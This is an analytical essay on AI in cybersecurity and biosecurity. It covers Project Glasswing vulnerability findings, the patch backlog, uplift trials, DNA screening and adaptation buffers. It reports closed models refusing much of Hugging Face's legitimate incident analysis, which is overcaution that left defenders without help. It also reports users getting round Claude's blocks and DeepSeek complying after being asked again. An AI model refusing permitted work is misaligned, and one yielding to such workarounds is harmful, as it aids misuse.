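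Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, though AISI can't say whether a faster trend has begun. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

### What defenders found with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public, saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Instead, it gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about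 150 more in June.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

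Later totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches (software updates that repair flaws), equal to about 7 per cent of the flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

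Outsiders can't check what the partners reported. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about that, withholding Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claims, because attackers could already use something as good.

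### Repairs lag far behind discoveries

More is public about the flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) published these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude identifies a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checks it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
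| The maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The maintainers who look after the software, often as volunteers, had patched about 12 per cent of the findings that reached them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to them without an outside check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took that number from Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details from the ledger until a disclosure period ends, so the ledger probably lags behind the actual number of fixes. Anthropic's own total was 421 when VulnCheck checked it for the September analysis, which suggests that maintainers have been patching about 100 flaws a month.

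At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports will be false alarms, and the pace may pick up, but this still looks much like the growing queue that Faghani describes.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By then, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably leaves out the unpatched flaws, so the typical wait could be much longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

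Companies that repair their own code seem to move faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy access to, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

The quality of the reports matters too, because volunteers have to check any that Anthropic sends unchecked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Outside firms confirmed a much higher share of findings as real, 94 per cent. One project may not be typical, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also shows that the 94 per cent includes duplicates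 and flaws that nobody intends to fix.

### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch protects people only once they install it, and some take a long time to do so. By September 2024, criminals were exploiting a flaw in SonicWall firewalls, devices that filter traffic entering a network. At least 48,933 were still exposed and unpatched that December, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Many of the owners had no security team. The best AI models at the time could manage only fairly simple attacks, so AI had little to do with the exploitation.

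AI could make such delays more dangerous. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out the flaw, and a capable model can help them do it quickly. Researchers therefore usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, or 90 days after finding it if no patch appears. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and money an attacker needs to find and exploit flaws.

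Better discovery of flaws also makes more work for the people who install patches. Microsoft's monthly release for August 2026 fixed 418 flaws, 62 of them critical (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). A large bank can employ people to test and install these patches, but a small clinic may put them off.

### The analogy with open-source software

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws in them. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library known for its security and used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. These findings are evidence against an argument that advocates of open models often draw from the history of open-source software, that somebody will notice the flaws because anyone can read the code.

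So the right to read code had not led enough people to read it carefully. AI makes careful reading much less work, and several groups now do it. VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this kind of overlap to favour the defender. It also means that a flaw reported to a maintainer but not yet fixed may not stay secret for long. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. VulnCheck seems to be mistaken in citing these as further evidence that others find the flaws first.

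The analogy is weakest for software that nobody maintains. If a project's only maintainer has lost interest, there may be nobody to release a patch, however many readers of the code find the flaw. Even when a patch exists, as with the SonicWall firewalls, somebody has to install it on each device.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the press reports that closed models blocked some of the company's defensive work in July. Language models sorted the company's security alerts and helped it notice the break-in. Other AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events and took hours, instead of the usual days, to work out what the attacker had reached.

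To analyse the log, Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of real attack material, which set off the closed models' safeguards. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused "a large part" of the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

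Hugging Face writes that this is not an argument against safety measures on closed models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

Anthropic has a scheme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. It had started an earlier version by May, two months before the attack. In October it reorganised the scheme into three tiers, the first of which covers incident response, according to CNA. Such a scheme helps only those who join before they need it, and they must still send their data to another company.

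AI helped Hugging Face notice and understand the break-in but did not prevent it. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, which included a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

### How attackers have used AI

There is less evidence about what criminals and states do with AI than about what models can do in tests. In late May 2026 the security company Sysdig documented attackers who used an AI agent after breaking in through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool. HaystackID, which reports this second-hand, adds that the US government had put the flaw on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, so anyone still exposed had had a month's warning.

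It is hard to tell from such cases whether attackers prefer closed or open-weight models, because victims usually can't see which model is attacking them. Hugging Face suspected either a closed model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, but the attackers were OpenAI's own models.

Companies that run closed models can search their records for criminals and state hackers and publish what they find. Nobody keeps such records for downloaded models. Published threat reports will therefore tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

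The safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop an attacker. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's test tasks but complied when AISI asked again a few times.

VulnCheck thinks the danger from models like Mythos Preview has been exaggerated. It identified 442 publicly listed flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that early access worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Attackers may also not have needed new flaws, because so many old ones remain unpatched.

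### How far this supports wide availability

The record supports the premise that strong AI is very useful to defenders. It also shows open-weight models can help defenders when closed ones refuse, although Hugging Face is only one case. The premise that more examiners lead to earlier repairs holds for organisations such as Mozilla, which can fix their own code, but it holds much less well for volunteers with thousands of reports to read.

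No one has tested whether defenders would still have the advantage if everyone had the best models. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's totals were found when it gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved. The results therefore show what defenders can do when attackers don't have the same model, which is closer to an argument for restricted access than for open access. But restriction also excludes some defenders, and HaystackID points out that those outside Glasswing face the same threats without access to the model.

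A head start may also be too short to help defenders much. If open-weight models took the usual 4 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview, an equivalent would have become available for attackers to download between August and early November 2026. By then, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. Defenders may get longer this time if such a large jump in capability is harder to match.

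The idea that rival AIs will restrain one another has been only partly tested. At Hugging Face, a weaker model helped people investigate an attack by stronger models after the attackers had broken in. That help was still very useful to the company, because it could rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen passwords.

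## What the record shows in biology

Biology is the hardest case for wide availability because a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent of disease) spreads by itself, while defenders have to develop, test, make and deliver every vaccine and treatment. Defenders also can't restore the victims of a disease the way Hugging Face could rebuild its machines after its break-in.

### Why defence is slower than attack

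In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described this as an asymmetry between attack and defence. Defenders must detect the disease, then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they are unusually quick, much of the damage happens before they can respond. He thinks better technology might eventually favour defenders, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

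In the statement Anthropic published in July, he added that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. His example of that best case was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

The history of those vaccines supports him on delivery more than on invention. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days, building on years of research into related viruses. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May, and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Most American adults could not get one until the spring of 2021, and many people in poorer countries waited much longer. The first vaccine took eleven months rather than years,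 but hardly any of that time was spent designing it. To make much difference, AI would have had to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery, although it might help more with designing a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen.

Such delays are harmful because infections multiply. If they double every week, a ten-week delay means about a thousand times as many infections, unless growth slows sooner because people start avoiding one another or most have already caught the disease.

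Amodei also worries about mirror life. The molecules of all known organisms have a particular handedness, and an organism built from their mirror images might be indigestible to everything that normally breaks down living matter. Scientists warned in 2024 that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time, though he grants that both the feasibility and the effects are very uncertain.

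### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a task. The best direct evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Neither group received training in laboratory methods beyond safety.

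| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. The first is between four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step.

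A gain of 1.4 times per task could multiply over a long project. If it applied separately to each of three tasks, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3 times, probably in part because the AI group did no better at one of them, assembling DNA.

Anthropic's own measurements from about the same time were higher. Amodei writes that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the trial's range and tripling is slightly outside it, though the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

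### Why the trial does not settle the question

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial like this would usually produce a null result even if AI helped considerably.

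Some of the failures also came from bad advice, which better models can correct. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for assembling DNA, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) went on to succeed. That low rate suggested that poor laboratory skill was the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The higher figure may overstate how easy the practical work was, since people who chose correctly were perhaps better at it too.

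Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that measures it.

AI makes a much bigger difference in work done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their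 own specialities. Novices had o3 in the laboratory trial, but most still failed. They may not have known what to ask, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish.

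Even if AI greatly improves novices' success in the laboratory, the danger might not rise by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

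### Trained scientists and newer models

A trial of novices can't measure how much AI helps organisations that already have laboratories and scientists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report from *The Guardian*, says experts see a more immediate risk from these organisations than from novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise such organisations have.

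In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements come from a company's tests of its own product, and the first matters more for states than for a lone novice.

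In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got round the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. One group planned experiments to help a bird flu virus adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so a user's intent may not be clear from the requests alone. Still, Anthropic knew about these requests only because they went through its service.

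Specialised AI models can now help design a simple virus. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and might be useful in medicine, and designing one that causes a pandemic is much harder. But specialised models can be fairly small, so controls aimed at the largest training runs could miss them.

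### How much protection skill and materials give

Many specialists say that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs advanced knowledge, special equipment and scarce biological materials, according to Digi24. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support this view.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on attackers' lack of practical skill, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory techniques. The trial gives some support to both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and five people in that group completed all the core tasks without AI. But nineteen out of twenty participants in the AI group did not complete all the core tasks, even though they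 were given a laboratory at no cost to them.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that the unskilled people whom AI would help most may lack the patience to spend months preparing an attack. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as many people are able to carry one out. But he considers impatience flimsy protection, because some terrorists prepare for years and one successful attack could kill millions.

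In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that governments will find physical components easier to control than the spread of knowledge. That seems right for many materials, since a company can refuse to ship a package. His argument also supports screening orders regardless of what happens with AI. Amodei supports screening too, but as a complement to safeguards on models rather than a replacement.

### Screening DNA orders

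Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks can stop an attacker who has instructions but no material, but many companies have done them badly or not at all. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

The United States had no federal requirement to screen when he wrote. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports that the government announced one on 5 November 2026 for research it funds. Federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who verify customers and screen orders. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real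 progress, but doubted whether the US standards agency, NIST, would get enough money to oversee it.

The policy leaves large gaps. It does not cover privately funded researchers or other countries, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only to new machines, although many older ones are in use. Scientists can also alter organisms without ordering DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT adds that some orders fall outside the screening requirement, but he hopes suppliers will screen all customers. Screening everyone matters because someone planning mass murder is unlikely to have a federal grant. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could close this gap with existing legislative text.

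Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. She expects this to spread screening through economic incentives instead of a treaty. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't sell to the United States.

Screening must also recognise dangers that are not on any list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, writes that a change to an American standard, due on 13 October, would require companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble any listed sequence. On 2 October, companies were still waiting for the promised guidance. Judging what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than looking for a match, and AI that designs new sequences will make unfamiliar ones more common.

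The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure refers only to suppliers that screen, both targets could be met with as few as 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) catching a dangerous order. The funder therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers would miss one.

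### Detecting outbreaks and cleaning the air

A head start is less useful for making vaccines than for repairing software, because defenders can't make a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has yet designed. But they can prepare defences such as outbreak monitoring, respirators and cleaner air, which work against many diseases.

Infected people shed genetic material, often before they see a doctor, and much of it ends up in sewage. Laboratories can test samples from treatment plants or airports for known pathogens. They can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which may reveal an unknown pathogen but costs more and requires someone to recognise it as dangerous. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it when 1/32 as many people are infected, though this only helps if people use the extra time to respond.

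Respirators are close-fitting masks that filter out airborne particles. An N95 respirator removes at least 95 per cent of particles in tests, and the filter works whatever pathogen the particles carry, though a poor fit lets unfiltered air in round the edges. Respirators help only if people have them and wear them. If a reusable respirator cost $30, buying one for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $10 billion, before storage and delivery.

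Filters and ultraviolet light can remove or disable pathogens in indoor air without people having to do anything. Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light, reaches less deeply into skin and eyes than the older germicidal kind, so lamps can run while people are in the room. But it can produce ozone, and researchers still know little about its long-term effects in ordinary buildings. Amodei lists it among the technologies that need more research and money.

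Together, these measures can shrink an outbreak even if each is far from perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. An outbreak shrinks when each infects fewer than one on average, so defenders must prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If respirators prevent half and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, the average falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A disease that spreads more easily would require more protection, and neither measure does much against one that spreads through food or insects.

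Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping people make weapons. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve new treatments faster, which would shorten a delay that better AI models cannot remove by themselves.

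### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

Anthropic runs a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks answers about biological weapons. Amodei says the classifier accounts for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users for some models. Someone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier, so researchers have tried to make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data.

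*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times that of earlier safeguards added after training. The models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

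Filtering does less when the model can look things up, because filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Data added later can also make a large difference. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Filtering may therefore stop people who depend on the model's own knowledge, but not a group that can supply what is missing. It is also unclear how well the results apply to much larger models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

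Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on modular training, in which different parts of a model learn different things. A developer could then presumably publish the model without the part that learned dangerous information. Amodei calls such methods promising, but information added later would cause the same problem.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological tasks, with access to a web browser. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

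OpenAI took this as a reason to publish, because gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to such arguments applies here, since a series of small additions could make open-weight models very dangerous. The study also tested only the training methods and tools OpenAI had in 2025, but an attacker can keep the weights and try newer methods years later.

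## Preparing society to withstand attacks

Attackers can keep improving a model once they have downloaded it, so restrictions built into models may only delay misuse. Resilience means expecting dangerous capabilities to spread and preparing society for the attacks that follow.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changing AI from adapting to it. A company changes AI when it filters a model's answers or keeps the weights secret. Society adapts when it reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues want society to do both, but they expect restrictions on AI to become less practical as more people can afford to train models. Restrictions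 also block good uses, since a filter that stops a terrorist's questions about viruses may also stop a medical student's.

In their framework, someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in an attack, the attack succeeds, and wider damage follows. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less attractive to attempt, which lowers the number of people able to attack (N) or the fraction who try (m) in the formula N × m × q. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds (q), and remedy limits the damage when one does.

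The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If each removes 80 per cent of the harm that would otherwise remain, only 0.8 per cent is left (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), though none is especially effective alone.

### An attack on a power grid

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had broken into three power companies using infected email attachments. They then stole passwords and learned to use the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. Bernardi and colleagues cite the attacks on Ukraine's grid as ones a state carried out without AI. They worry that AI could enable similar attacks by terrorist groups, which have less reason than a state to fear retaliation.

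Avoidance could include agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers, though prosecution won't deter someone who expects to die. Bernardi and colleagues also count early detection of intruders as avoidance. The Ukrainian companies had months to notice the hackers.

Defence could start with a second login step, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Power companies can warn one another about attacks, and AI can find and repair flaws in their software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to build systems that do this automatically. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43.

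The Ukrainian companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. A more automated grid might have taken longer to restore. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid and schemes to compensate victims. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all power for reasons unrelated to hacking, and restored most of it within a day.

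Recovery takes much longer if the attackers destroy equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Factories build large power transformers to order, and American buyers have recently had to wait two years or more for one. A power company can therefore replace a transformer quickly only if it owned a spare before the attack.

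### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments should use that time to build defences, because an indefinite ban on a fixed level of ability becomes harder to enforce as that level becomes cheaper to reach.

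She compares such a ban to nuclear controls in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land has enough uranium in the soil to make one, and inspectors have to watch all these landowners. Real nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium.

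Toner's strategy works only if defences are in place before the capability is common, or

T ≤ W + L + D

where T is the time needed to build the defence, W is the warning before the capability first appears, L is the lag before it would spread anyway, and D is any extra delay from restrictions. AISI's estimate of L for cyberattacks is 4 to 7 months.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within 4 to 7 months? |
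|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for one serious open-source flaw, where maintainers have done so | About two weeks on average | Yes |
| Phasing in the US rule on DNA orders | 340 days | No |
| Getting a new large power transformer | Two years or more | No |
| Patching the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026, at the recent pace | More than three years | No |

Even when a patch is ready, users may be slow to install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Power companies may also have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can update control equipment.

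If a transformer takes 24 months to arrive and L is 4 to 7 months, the other 17 to 20 months must come from warning and extra delay. The safest course is to order the transformer now, without waiting for evidence that AI can help someone destroy one. This carries little risk, since a spare is also useful after a storm or a bombing. People can make W as long as they choose for defences that work against many threats.

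A defence against a particular threat can't start so early, and sometimes there may be no warning. In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand even quantum computers. The US government had aimed to move its own systems by 2035, so a rapid move would compress years of planned work. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, that the situation was not yet clear, but warned readers that AI will gain abilities they had not considered in advance.

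The lag between open-weight models and the leading ones can also shrink. Goemans and colleagues report that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

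### Three ways to gain time

Giving defenders early access to a model, as in Project Glasswing, lets them start work before the public or attackers have it. This uses the buffer but doesn't necessarily lengthen it. Withholding a model from the public may also lengthen the buffer, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't access. The head start can still be too short, as it may have been for many of the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports.

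In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg proposes giving the government training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This would let the work start even earlier. If training takes three months and the halfway copy is already useful, the government gains about six weeks. Added to the usual lag, that makes five and a half to eight and a half months, enough time for many patches but not for replacing an electrical transformer. A checkpoint may also be weaker than the finished model, so the government could miss an ability that appears late in training.

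Zuckerberg offers checkpoints as a way to avoid delaying public releases. He calls even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable" and opposes a fixed review timeline for every model. But he acknowledges that a company more than a few months ahead might make its model safer by taking longer.

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, proposed a form of delayed open release. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recommends giving this protection to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of their risks. A power company that knew the release date could plan its own work around it.

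The Manhattan Institute's plan can provide only limited time because it also aims to replace Chinese open-weight models with American ones. Chinese models already account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5 per cent for American models. If Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, an American company that waits a year will publish a model worse than its Chinese rivals' models. So the schedule can't delay releases by much more than the existing lag. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models will be strong enough to compete, but also safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the company's technology.

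Toner also supports lengthening the buffer through limited delays to open releases and better forecasting, including trials of how much AI helps novices. By 2025 she thought that work on defences should already have begun, because models were close to helping novices make known pathogens.

### Who counts as a defender

Someone has to decide who gets into each early access scheme. Anthropic chooses the members of its own schemes, and it can vet a large bank more easily than it can vet a pseudonymous volunteer who maintains a small program, even though the bank may use that program.

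A government could instead choose who gets early access to AI models, but it isn't purely a defender. WannaCry used a tool from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the underlying Windows flaw secret for spying until somebody leaked the agency's tools. A government with early access would also be tempted to keep some flaws secret. Lawfare criticises government model reviews in which the standards are unknown, the legal authority is contested, and approval may depend on a company's relations with officials. Public rules and a right of appeal would help, though attackers could use them to learn what to fake.

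In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) would avoid most of this choosing by making access broad. He thinks defending critical infrastructure requires this, because the people who run a site can then make it more secure themselves. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His argument is strong for small organisations that a committee would not think to include. But giving everyone access also ends defenders' head start over attackers, and that extra time may be more useful to a small clinic than access to the model.

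Another option is to give everyone access to a model but restrict what they can do with it. The model's provider could let anyone scan software for flaws, but only software they can prove is theirs. This might work for a power company's private code, but it would do little for the open-source programs the company uses, because an attacker can download the same programs and scan their own copies.

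### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers restricting uses to restricting users. His broader programme is called d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that technology could make the future much better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He didn't expect profit-seeking companies to develop enough of the technologies that reduce the harm from others. In February 2026 he was still arguing against "undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

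Formal verification, one of the technologies Vitalik Buterin favours, means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It can rule out whole classes of flaws, though the specification itself may be wrong. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, Buterin said in autumn 2026 that the world needed as much time as possible to review old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrived.

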